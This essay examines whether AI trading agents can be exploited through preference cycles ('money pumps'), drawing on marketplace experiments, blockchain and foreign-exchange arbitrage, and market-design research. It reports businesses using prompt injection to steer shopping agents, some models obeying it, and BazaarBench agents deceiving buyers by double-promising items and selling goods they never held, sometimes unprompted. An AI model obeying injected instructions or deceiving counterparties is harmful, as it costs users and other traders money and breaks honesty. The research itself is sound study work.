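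The argument is right that an option may be more likely to appear in an answer because it has a common name or comes first in a list (position bias), even if the agent would gain nothing from choosing it. The argument also fits the contradictions between separate chats, since each answer depends on the text the model is given and nothing forces the answers to agree.

Predicting the next word doesn't by itself make cyclic preferences inevitable. Suppose a program looks up two goods in a fixed ranking and gives a probability of 1 to the name of the better one. It is a next-word predictor, because it takes in text and assigns probabilities to the next word, yet it has no cycles among the ranked goods. Training can push a language model towards the same behaviour, but only experiments can show how close a given model has come.

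Buchanan and Foster show that a model's scores within one question always form a ranking, so a cycle can appear only when the scores from separate questions disagree. Four of their twelve models had no cycles in the chains tested, so their results don't guarantee cycles among any particular goods. The models in Filbry and colleagues' single-chat tests didn't always contradict themselves either.

Every language model may well have a preference cycle somewhere, perhaps among strangely worded offers that no researcher has tried, and no finite test can rule this out. Such a cycle matters to commerce only if an exploiter could make more money from it than they would spend finding it.

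Some noise is unavoidable in these models. If the temperature is above zero, every possible answer has at least a tiny probability, so an agent will occasionally accept an offer that it would normally refuse. This makes the agent exploitable in principle, but it may not be worth exploiting. If it accepts a pointless 50-cent swap once in 10,000 offers and each offer costs 1 cent, the exploiter spends about $100 to earn 50 cents.

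### Repairing the choices from outside

*Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) demonstrates vulnerabilities in language models and proposes ways to repair them. Developers can train models to be more coherent, but owners can already block some pumps by adding software around an existing model.

For example, suppose an agent, when asked repeatedly, picks B over A 90% of the time, C over B 80% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. The software can discard the weakest preference, A over C, and store the ranking C, B, A, from best to worst. An agent that starts with A might still pay 50 cents for B and another 50 cents for C. It would then have its highest-ranked good and refuse to pay for A, so the pump would stop after two swaps.

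This repair takes little work for a small catalogue. To add a new good to a ranking of 20, the software can compare it with the middle good, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most five comparisons, or 50 questions if the software repeats each comparison ten times. Software can also repair forecasts by using a standard optimization to find the closest coherent set of probabilities before the agent places any bets.

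A stored ranking is harder to maintain when the user's needs change. A company may prefer fast computing blocks on Monday and cheap ones on Friday, and it would be right to swap back. The agent will miss useful trades if the software never updates the ranking, but the exploiter can restart the pump if the software updates it whenever the model's preferences change. The software therefore needs evidence from the user, not the seller, that the user's situation has changed, such as a new deadline or a larger workload.

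## What has gone wrong when AI agents traded?

A model loses nothing by picking the worse of two portfolios in a questionnaire, but agents have also made mistakes when researchers let them spend real or simulated money. They took the first offer that arrived, believed false claims, conceded too easily on price and bought things their users didn't need. None of the experiments below reports an agent that traded its way back to what it started with and had less money, but few of them allowed for this.

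### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask about their menus and amenities, choose a proposal and pay.

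The score for each purchase was

Utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If the meal usually costs $10, an agent that pays $9 for the right one gains its customer $11. If the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses $9.

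When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results didn't help. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

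Part of the explanation may be that the agents rarely waited for a second proposal. They accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased. In the contractor market, it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage that is well below the reported range. These acceptance rates don't measure how much money the habit cost.

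The order of the search results mattered much less. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only the small model Qwen3-4B had a strong bias, picking the third business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. Buchanan and Foster found a much stronger position bias with identical portfolios, so a questionnaire may poorly predict how a model chooses from a list of sellers. Another study of shopping agents, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), found that a product's position on the page and its labels both affected the agents' choices.

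An agent that takes the first offer gives up one of its defences against a money pump, because rivals can't undercut an exploiter the agent has already paid.

### Believing the seller

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some invented awards, claimed 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent. In the stronger version, businesses announced an emergency and told agents not to contact competitors.

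| Model | Fake awards, fake reviews and scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version worked to some extent in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Cheats received more payments | Cheats often received all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Cheats received more payments, especially with fake awards and reviews | Cheats often received all the payments |
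| Qwen3-4B | Cheats received more payments, especially with fake awards and reviews | Cheats often received all the payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Made too few payments to judge | Made too few payments to judge |

The sellers in that market cheated because the experimenters wrote their descriptions. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they write their own. They simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded for 30 days, starting with goods and prices from a sample of eBay listings. They then copied the market's final state, put a different model in charge of 20 of the agents, and ran each copy for another week. There were 45 copies, one for each combination of three starting markets, five models and three sets of instructions.

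The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. All five models still tried to promise the same item to several buyers, 71 times in total. With sales targets and deadlines added to the instructions, the number rose to 107, though nobody had told the agents to break the rules.

A third set of instructions told the 20 agents to get money out of other traders, for instance by listing goods they didn't have. The share of their agreed sales that went through with the item missing or in worse condition than stated rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. This share rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for the newer GPT-5.5. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly because agents sold goods they had never held.

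Inspection would have removed nearly all of that gain. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results as if buyers who inspected a faulty or missing item had refused it, and cheating then raised weekly earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18. The recalculation is optimistic because it assumes that every inspection reveals the problem. It also doesn't account for how refusals might have changed the agents' later behaviour.

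A money pump would pass such an inspection because every good in it is exactly as described. But exploiters have little reason to look for preference cycles while false listings work. In one case, a seller running GPT-OSS-120B accepted $150 for a vacuum cleaner it didn't own, and the three-good pump needs 100 laps to take that much. In a market that eliminates fraud, pumps may be one of the few ways left to exploit agents.

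### Weak bargaining

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings. The company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. For a week, their agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in an office chat channel, and nobody could step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

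Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to run on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two versions, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so each difference was about an eighth of the price. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

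People didn't notice the difference. They rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Nobody lost money through having Haiku, because goods changed hands only in a version that used Opus throughout.

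Telling agents to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. An owner who wants better deals may therefore have to pay for a better model.

These trades were bad bargains, not money pumps, but the gaps would matter more if an agent sold an item and later bought it back. Suppose an Opus agent buys an item from a Haiku agent and then sells it back. If the two gaps simply add up, the Haiku agent sells for $2.45 less than another Haiku agent would have paid and buys back for $2.68 more than another Haiku agent would have charged. It loses $5.13 on the round trip, about a quarter of the average price. Anthropic doesn't report any such round trips.

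Other negotiation tests have produced cruder failures. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had one agent buy from another. Buyers sometimes overpaid or exceeded their budgets, and some negotiations didn't end. Wang and colleagues note that sellers in the same test also breached their cost limits. Ordinary software could stop an agent from spending $550 on a $500 budget, whatever the agent's preferences are.

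### Shops run by agents

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (instructions quoted in Willison, *Project Vend*). Staff messaged it on the office chat system and talked it into giving discounts and selling at a loss.

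A later version ran in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. According to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*, it started with $1,000 and ruined itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists then persuaded it to give away the PlayStation, the fish and the rest of its stock.

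Of these cases, the shop's PlayStation purchase comes closest to a full money-pump cycle. The shop bought a PlayStation and gave it away, which left it with no PlayStation and less money than it started with. If it had kept buying consoles and giving them away, its choices would have formed a cycle, in which it preferred a console to the purchase price, nothing to a console, and the purchase price to nothing. But the reports describe only one console, and journalists worked to persuade the agent between the purchase and the gift. A single change of mind under pressure from customers shows that the agent was easily persuaded. To show a preference cycle, it would have to make both choices again without that pressure.

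The customers in these shops were colleagues and journalists who enjoyed testing the agent, so the losses are weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would try to exploit it. But they do show that an agent can lose real money to people who only talk to it.

### The second snowboard

When one Project Deal participant collected his purchases, he found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. This was a single duplicate purchase rather than a money pump, because he went home with two snowboards. In a money pump, the agent would have sold or swapped his first snowboard, then traded back to the same model at a net loss.

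The agent made this mistake because it had been told that he liked that kind of snowboard, but apparently not that he already had one. Asking him would have prevented it. If he sold the spare at a loss, he would be back where he started with less money, but the cause would still be a short interview rather than a cycle in anyone's preferences.

Missing information was also the main problem in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees at six offices each offered a book and sent an agent to trade it for one they would like better. Each employee also ranked ten books. After a five-minute chat, the agents put 61% of the pairs of these books in the same order as their owners, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that acts on a pair it has in the wrong order trades away a book its owner likes better, even if the agent's own ranking contains no cycle.

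### Sorting the losses

The table puts each loss into one of five classes: weak bargaining, deception, position bias, plain error and preference cycle. Some losses could fit either of two classes because the reports leave out the details needed to choose between them.

| Loss | Reported by | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the first proposal when a later one is better | Bansal and colleagues | Position bias |
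| Paying a business that lied or injected instructions | Bansal and colleagues | Deception |
| Choosing worse from 100 results than from three | Bansal and colleagues | Plain error, perhaps with position bias |
| Favouring products for their place on the page or their labels | Allouah and colleagues | Position bias, or deception if a label is false |
| Buying goods that were missing, worse than described or promised to someone else | Wang and colleagues | Deception |
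| Worse prices with the weaker model | Anthropic | Weak bargaining |
| Overpaying and bargaining without end | Zhu and colleagues | Weak bargaining |
| Spending more than the budget | Zhu and colleagues | Plain error |
| Discounts and gifts to persistent customers | Anthropic, PYMNTS | Weak bargaining, or deception if the customers lied |
| Ordering a games console, wine and a fish for a newsroom kiosk | Futurism | Plain error |
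| A second identical snowboard | Anthropic | Plain error |
| Trading away a book the owner preferred | Anthropic | Plain error |

None of the losses belong in the last class. Deception is the most likely of the classes to cost an agent the full price of a purchase, while weak bargaining usually costs it a few dollars.

Position bias matters most for money pumps because, as the previous section showed, an exploiter can use it to build a pump without a true preference cycle. The marketplace experiments confirm that the order of offers affects what agents buy. They don't show that an exploiter could use this to make an agent pay repeatedly, since each customer in Magentic Marketplace was shopping for one order.

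### Could these experiments have recorded a pump?

Most of these experiments couldn't have produced a money pump. In Magentic Marketplace, an agent bought a meal or a contractor's service and had no way to resell it. Businesses also couldn't approach customers, so a business trying to exploit an agent would have had to wait for it to come back. Bansal and colleagues suggest resale as a possible extension, with agents that both buy and sell. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents could propose trades to one another and go back on them, but each interaction ended with the agents consuming goods, which left little to trade back.

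Project Deal let agents both buy and sell, but they traded too little for a money pump. Each of its 186 deals involved two agents, so the average agent took part in 5.4 deals. A cycle through three goods takes six deals if the agent has to sell each good before it buys the next. Although 161 items sold more than once, each sale took place in a different version of the market, so these were not resales.

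BazaarBench came much closer to testing for money pumps, because agents could resell what they had bought and the platform recorded each item's owner and what they had paid. The tested agents made about five deals each in a simulated week under ordinary instructions, and the starting markets ran for 30 days. Wang and colleagues counted six kinds of failure, but selling an item and later buying it back for more wasn't one of them. They have released the records, so someone could search them for cases of this.

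Even that search would probably find little, because nobody in the market was trying to run a pump. The agents told to exploit others had a list of suggested methods that included false listings but not repeated swaps, so their choice of fraud isn't evidence that pumps don't work.

An agent is unlikely to trade all the way around a preference cycle by accident. Suppose an agent in a market of 20 goods holds A, and its only cycle is that it will trade A for B, B for C, and C for A. If three traders in turn each offer it one of the 19 goods it doesn't hold, chosen at random, the chance that they offer B, then C, then A is 1 in 19³, or 1 in 6,859. An exploiter who knows the cycle makes those three offers every time.

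The lack of recorded pumps is therefore weak evidence about how agents would fare against someone looking for cycles to exploit. It is better evidence about markets without such a person, where agents lose money in other ways first. To cut these losses soon, the best places to start are false listings and hasty acceptance.

Public prices may protect AI agents trading with each other less than they protect people in human markets. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, prices settle at the competitive level less reliably when language models trade than when people do.

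### An experiment that would find one

BazaarBench already has most of what a proper test needs, including resale, ownership records and the ability to restart a market from a saved state. The design below is an original proposal that adds an exploiter to such a market.

The goods would be 20 reservations for computing time on a date months away, so that agents could trade them back and forth. Each agent would have a written description of its user's needs. The description would stay the same throughout, because otherwise an agent that reversed a trade might just be responding to new circumstances.

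Before trading began, the researchers would run the $19 search for cycles twice on each model, once with each order of the goods. They would then know which agents had true cycles, which had only position bias and which had neither.

Next, they would run copies of the same market with different counterparties:

1. Honest traders only, to show how often agents complete a lap by accident.
2. A script that knows the agent's cycle and offers the three swaps in order.
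3. A script that knows nothing about cycles but chooses the order and wording of each offer.
4. A language model whose only instruction is to profit from repeated swaps, without lying about the goods.

If the second version produced laps and the fourth didn't, agents would be exploitable in principle but hard for an ordinary opponent to probe. If the third version produced laps, a coherent ranking wouldn't be enough to protect agents.

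The experiment would mainly measure the number of laps and the premium at each swap. It would also measure *q*, the probability that an agent goes on to another lap, which was an assumption in the break-even model. About 400 decisions on whether to start another lap would be enough to estimate *q* to within five percentage points. If none of 300 independent agents completed a lap, the true rate would probably be below 1%. However, 300 copies of one model with the same instructions would provide much less evidence than 300 different agents, because they would tend to make the same choices.

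Some laps would be noise, since between 4% and 8% of the actions changed when Wang and colleagues gave models the same market situation a second time. The researchers could therefore replay each completed lap several times from the saved state, reversing the order of the goods within each offer in half of the replays. A lap that rarely recurs is noise, one that recurs only in the original order comes from position bias, and one that recurs in both orders is good evidence of a true cycle.

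Finally, researchers could add defences one at a time, such as a public price list, a 5-cent charge for each offer, or a running record of the agent's holdings and spending. The record is the one to try first, because an agent that can't see it held A an hour ago can't tell that it has just paid $1.50 to get A back.

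## What happens in markets already run by trading software?

Token exchanges on blockchains and the foreign exchange market already have several of the conditions for a money pump. In both, software makes cheap, repeated trades in assets that are easy to trade back. When prices are inconsistent, bots usually profit from the difference and close it within seconds, even if it is worth less than a dollar. Competition reduces the bots' profits, but the money often goes to whoever decides the order of trades instead of back to the trader who lost it.

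### Three prices that multiply to more than one

A decentralized exchange is a set of programs on a blockchain that let people swap tokens without a broker. Each program manages a pool of two tokens supplied by depositors. In a common design, the price of a small swap is the ratio of the two amounts in the pool. A swap in one pool doesn't change the price in any other, so prices across pools can be inconsistent, as in this invented example.

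| Pool | Contents | Price of a small swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 X and 2,000 Y | 1 X buys 2 Y |
| 2 | 2,000 Y and 6,000 Z | 1 Y buys 3 Z |
| 3 | 6,000 Z and 1,020 X | 1 Z buys 0.17 X |

A bot that swaps X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X multiplies its X by 2 × 3 × 0.17 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. If each pool charges a fee of 0.3%, the result is

2 × 3 × 0.17 × 0.997³ ≈ 1.011

Trading around such a circle for profit is called cyclic arbitrage. With these fees, it is profitable only if the three prices multiply to more than about 1.009.

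The 1.1% gain applies only to a tiny trade, because each swap moves the pool's price against the bot. The most profitable trade here starts with about 1.8 X. If X is worth $100, the bot puts in $181 and makes 98 cents before the network's fee. After that trade, the remaining gap is too small to cover the pools' fees.

Who pays the 98 cents depends on how the gap arose. Suppose the pools' prices were consistent until someone sold about 10 X into pool 3. The sale lowered the price of X there, so the seller received about $10 less than at the earlier price. The bot collects a tenth of that, and the depositors keep the rest. But if X has become more expensive everywhere else and pool 3's price hasn't caught up, the depositors lose, because the pool sells their X too cheaply.

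### How large the gaps are and how long they last

The real sums are about as small as in the example. In *The Origins of MEV*, Seoev, Belousov and colleagues (2026) counted 360,026 such arbitrages by bots on the blockchain Polygon between 2 and 29 March 2026, or nearly 13,000 a day. They were worth $334,799 in total, about 93 cents each. Several of the researchers work for an arbitrage firm.

In a smaller sample from February, one earlier trade was the main cause of the opportunity in 96.7% of cases. When Seoev and colleagues could trace a gap's origin, a bot had almost always exploited the gap within seven blocks, or about 14 seconds.

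Foreign exchange has the same kind of cycle, called triangular arbitrage. Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008), in *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, give an example in which a trader sells euros at 1.2065 dollars, sells the dollars at 115.72 yen and buys euros back at 139.60 yen:

1.2065 × 115.72 / 139.60 ≈ 1.000116

On €10 million, that is a profit of €1,159. The product is normally just below 1, because dealers sell each currency for slightly more than they pay for it.

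Fenn and colleagues found 10,018 arbitrage opportunities among the euro, the dollar and the Swiss franc in four weeks of data from October 2005. About 60% lasted a second or less, and 94% were worth less than one basis point (0.01%), or $100 on a $1 million trade.

Earlier studies found gaps that lasted many minutes, and in one case more than two hours. Those studies used indicative quotes, which a bank doesn't have to honour, whereas Fenn and colleagues used prices at which a trader could deal.

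### Did software close the gaps?

Triangular opportunities became rarer as software took over more of the trading. Fenn and colleagues compared one week from each of three years. Opportunities in the yen cycle fell from 4,220 in the 2003 week to 2,963 in the 2005 week, and the share that lasted less than a second rose from 40% to 62%. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Execution Risk and Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets*, also report that opportunities became rarer and briefer, which they think is most likely due to algorithmic trading.

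Economists disagree about how trading software reduced triangular arbitrage opportunities. Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the reduction came mainly when computers accepted prices that others had posted. This fits the usual account, in which arbitrageurs close price gaps by trading on them. Mahmoodzadeh and Tseng (2019), in *Spot Arbitrage in FX Market and Algorithmic Trading*, argue that algorithms make gaps harder to open by posting prices, rather than improving prices by exploiting errors. They add that competition between these algorithms also creates some gaps as a by-product.

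The gaps became rarer on both accounts, so the disagreement is only about how much money was lost in the process. That matters for anyone who hopes competition will protect AI agents. If arbitrageurs close the gaps, someone has to lose money before prices improve, but nobody has to if the traders who post prices prevent the gaps.

### What rivals do to an exploiter's profit

In foreign exchange, competition makes even a visible profit hard to collect. A trader who completes two of the three trades and misses the third has to undo the position, which typically costs about 1.5 basis points. A completed cycle earned less than half a basis point on average in the yen data. Fenn and colleagues calculate the success rate needed to break even as

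*p* = 1 / (1 + gain/loss)

which comes to about 80%. If five equally fast traders chase every opportunity, each will succeed only 20% of the time.

In a simulation, a trader who staked €1 million on every yen opportunity and never missed one made just under €400,000 in four weeks. That took more than 17,000 cycles and about €102,000 in transaction costs. When the trader missed a fifth of the opportunities that lasted less than a second, the profit fell to around €100,000, about the same as the costs.

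On blockchains, bots also compete by paying to go first. Base broadly puts the highest-paying transactions first, so a bot can overtake a rival by raising its fee. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) found that the winning fee rises towards the full value of the opportunity as more bots compete.

A simple auction shows why. Suppose *n* bots each value an opportunity at some amount between zero and a known maximum, with every amount equally likely, and only the winner pays its bid. Each bot's best bid is then (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value. With two bots, the winner keeps half the value. With ten, it keeps a tenth, or about 9 cents of a 93-cent arbitrage.

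Speed matters too, though less than the fee. On Base, late arrival made a higher bidder lose in at most 2.7% of contested opportunities, weighted by value. In July 2025 the network went from one auction every two seconds to ten shorter ones in the same time. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that the change cut the fees arbitrage bots paid by 59%, based on a comparison of 3,032 arbitrage addresses with similarly active ones that didn't compete for arbitrage. When auctions are closer together, price gaps are smaller and fewer rivals arrive in time.

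Other bots pay to submit speculative transactions, which check many pools and trade only if they find a profit. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, found that only 6.3% of arbitrage bots' attempts on Base led to a trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum's main network, where fees are much higher. Arbitrage bots used more than half of Base's computing capacity in early 2025 but paid less than a quarter of the fees.

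This is good evidence that cheap trading leads to mass probing. If one attempt in 16 succeeds and earns 93 cents, the bot can spend up to 5.8 cents per attempt without losing money. A 5-cent charge per attempt would cut its average profit to less than a cent per attempt.

*To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) models what happens when anyone can start a bot. New bots enter until the average one only breaks even. For example, if the available arbitrage is worth $1,000 a day and a bot costs $50 a day to run, 20 bots enter. If the cost falls to $10, the number rises to 100, and the bots still make no profit overall. With free entry, cheaper trades therefore attract more exploiters, whereas the single exploiter in the break-even model keeps the whole saving.

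The money is split less evenly in real markets. On Polygon, the top 1% of arbitrageurs took 80% of it. Arbitrage between a blockchain and an ordinary exchange has also stayed very profitable, according to *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025), although it requires capital, fast systems and a willingness to hold tokens whose price may fall. Profits last longest where it is hard for rivals to enter. An exploiter who alone knew of an AI agent's preference cycle would be protected from rivals until someone else found it.

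### Does the victim gain from the competition?

When exploiters compete by paying to go first, the victim usually loses the same amount, but the money goes to someone else. *Boost+* (2026) describes how arbitrage bots on Ethereum offer a share of their profit to builders, the firms that assemble blocks of transactions. Builders then bid to have their block added to the chain, and the winning bid goes to the proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add a block.

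*Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) simulated 1,000 of these block auctions. Proposers received nearly 95% of the blocks' value, because the winning builder had to bid about as much as the second-best builder could afford. Arbitrageurs kept a much larger share in the early years. *A2MM* (2021) puts their revenue from trading between two exchanges at an average of $118,626 a day, against $25,730 for miners, who decided the order of transactions at the time.

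None of these payments goes back to the person whose trade opened the gap. Anchuri and colleagues argue that ordinary users ultimately pay the bots' fees through worse prices.

Victims gain if exploiters compete by lowering the price of a swap. But if an exploiter pays 40 cents for the right to make the 50-cent offer first, the agent still pays 50 cents.

How an agent chooses among offers partly determines whether exploiters compete on price or speed. An agent that compares offers will trade with the cheapest exploiter. But if it accepts the first proposal, as most models often did in the Magentic Marketplace experiment, exploiters will spend their money on speed and the agent will still pay 50 cents.

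Fast trading can also help victims by keeping prices up to date. The longer a pool's price stays fixed, the further the outside price can move, and the depositors' loss grows with the square of that move. Anchuri and colleagues cite a study that found that arbitrage losses were 20% to 70% lower when blocks arrived every tenth of a second instead of every 12 seconds. Some loss remains at any speed because prices sometimes jump.

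However, Chaboud and colleagues note that algorithms may impose higher costs on slower traders, because a fast trader can accept a price that a slow one hasn't had time to update.

### Price limits and private routes

Traders have learned to defend themselves against predictable losses, such as those from sandwich attacks. In a sandwich attack, a bot sees a pending order, buys first to push up the price, and sells after the order goes through. *SoK* (2022) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme case. A trader swaps 50 X for Y in a pool that holds 50 X and 200 Y, expecting to receive 99.8 Y. The attacker first buys Y with 26 X, so the trader receives only 52.2 Y. By the pool's pricing formula, the attacker can then sell its Y for about 58 X, a profit of 32 X.

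A price limit prevents most of this loss. If the trader refuses to accept less than 99 Y, the order fails at any worse price, so the trader can lose at most 0.8 Y to an attacker. But a tight limit also blocks the trade when the price moves for reasons other than an attack.

Traders can also hide their orders. An Ethereum transaction normally waits in a public queue that every builder can see. Arbitrage bots usually avoid this queue and send their transactions to builders privately, according to *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (2025). Ordinary users can do the same, which hides their orders from bots that watch the queue, though the builder still sees them.

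These defences would protect less against a money pump. A private route doesn't help when the exploiter is the counterparty, because the agent has to show it the order. A price limit works only if it is based on an outside price, because an agent that sets the limit by its own preferences will approve all three 50-cent charges.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In these markets, each of the three pools has a consistent price, but the prices are inconsistent with one another, so a trader can profit only by combining trades across all three. A money pump instead exploits one agent's inconsistent preferences.

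Price contradictions between pools are also much easier to find than cycles in an agent's preferences. Anyone can read what a pool contains and multiply the prices, but an exploiter has to question an agent or study its purchases. An agent can also stop after the second swap, while a pool has to execute any trade that fits its formula.

Blockchain bots can avoid the risk of such a refusal by putting all their swaps into a single transaction, which either goes through completely or has no effect. An exploiter can't easily do this to an agent, because a single contract for all three swaps would make it clear that the agent was paying $1.50 for the block of computing time it already has.

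Each arbitrage trade also moves the prices closer together, until the opportunity is gone. Running an agent through a money pump, however, doesn't change its preferences unless the agent learns from it or someone corrects them. A second exploiter could therefore repeat the same three swaps, and competition alone wouldn't remove the cycle in the agent's preferences.

Software's speed in exploiting a contradiction it can detect, even for a small profit, does carry over. The lap in the break-even model earns $1.47 when each trade costs a cent, which is more than the average arbitrage on Polygon. If a cycle in a widely used model became public, and the goods were easy to get, the owners of its copies would probably have little time to correct it.

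## Can market rules make up for incoherent traders?

The rules of a market might stop anyone from profiting from a cycle in an agent's preferences, even though competition doesn't remove the cycle. Economists have evidence that good rules can make up for poor traders. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a market experiment with programs that chose their prices at random, and the market still produced nearly all the possible gains from trade. This doesn't show that market rules can protect an agent from a money pump, because the programs had no preference cycles and couldn't resell what they bought. But market rules do affect how much an exploiter can charge for a swap.

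### How a continuous double auction works

In a continuous double auction, any buyer can post a bid and any seller can post an ask at any time, and everyone can see the best of each. When a new bid is at or above the lowest ask, or a new ask is at or below the highest bid, the buyer and seller trade at the older quote's price. For example, if the lowest ask is $6, a buyer who bids $7 pays $6. Most large stock exchanges use this kind of auction.

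In experiments, researchers tell each buyer what the good is worth to it and each seller what the good costs to supply. A buyer who values the good at $10 and pays $6 gains $4. Allocative efficiency is the total gain of all the traders divided by the largest total that any set of trades could produce.

### Traders that bid at random

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes how the experiment came about. In a course on program trading, 12 students traded an unnamed good by keyboard, six as buyers and six as sellers. Supply and demand implied a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices quickly settled near that range, though none of them knew it. Programs written by the students then traded in the same market. Their prices started near $100 and reached the same range, but fluctuated more.

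The students wanted to compete against a program by their teachers, so Gode and Sunder wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value, and a seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200. Gode and Sunder called these programs zero-intelligence traders. The programs had no memory and didn't learn, and their only restriction was that they couldn't quote a price at which they would lose money.

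Allocative efficiency was about 99%, nearly the same as with the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain it and found none. When they dropped the no-loss rule and let the programs quote any price, the market was no longer efficient. They concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' intelligence or motives.

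### A market with three buyers and three sellers

A small hypothetical market shows why random bidding works so well. Three buyers value the good at $10, $8 and $3, three sellers have costs of $2, $4 and $9, and each wants to trade one unit. The largest possible total gain is (10 + 8) − (2 + 4) = $12, when the $10 and $8 buyers trade with the $2 and $4 sellers.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the exchange picks one buyer and one seller at random, and each quotes a random price of up to $10 within the no-loss rule. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade and leave. Otherwise, the exchange picks again. For a buyer with value *v* and a seller with a lower cost *c*, the chance that a pair of quotes leads to a trade is

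P = (*v* − *c*)² / (2*v* × (10 − *c*))

| | Seller with $2 cost | Seller with $4 cost | Seller with $9 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with $10 value | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Buyer with $8 value | 28% | 17% | 0% |
| Buyer with $3 value | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The $10 buyer is about 19 times as likely as the $3 buyer to trade when meeting the $2 seller. Buyers with high values can bid more, so they usually get the goods even without a strategy. Averaged over every possible sequence of trades, the total gain is $11.31, or 94% of the maximum. Without the no-loss rule, all six traders eventually trade, including the $3 buyer and the $9 seller, and the total gain is (10 + 8 + 3) − (2 + 4 + 9) = $6, or 50% of the maximum.

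Sunder also reports how badly random bidders can do in the worst case. Suppose one buyer values a costless good at $1, unlimited others value it at β dollars each, and the highest bidder gets it. The best bid among the others will be close to β, so the $1 buyer wins with probability 1 − β. Expected efficiency is therefore

(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²

This is lowest, at 75%, when β is 0.5, because a rival with a low value rarely wins and one with a high value does little harm by winning. If sellers also compete by posting asks, the minimum rises to 81%.

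### Random shoppers and sensible totals

Gode and Sunder built on a 1962 argument by the economist Gary Becker. Becker imagined consumers who choose at random among the bundles that use up their budget, as *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* explains. When a good's price rises, the most each consumer can afford falls, and so does the average amount they buy. Peck (2006) gives average demand as half of income divided by price.

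Suppose 1,000 agents have $12 each. At $2 a unit, each can buy up to six units and buys three on average, so they buy about 3,000 in total. If the price rises to $3, they buy about 2,000. Peck points out that a coherent buyer who always spent half its income on the good would buy the same amount as the average agent.

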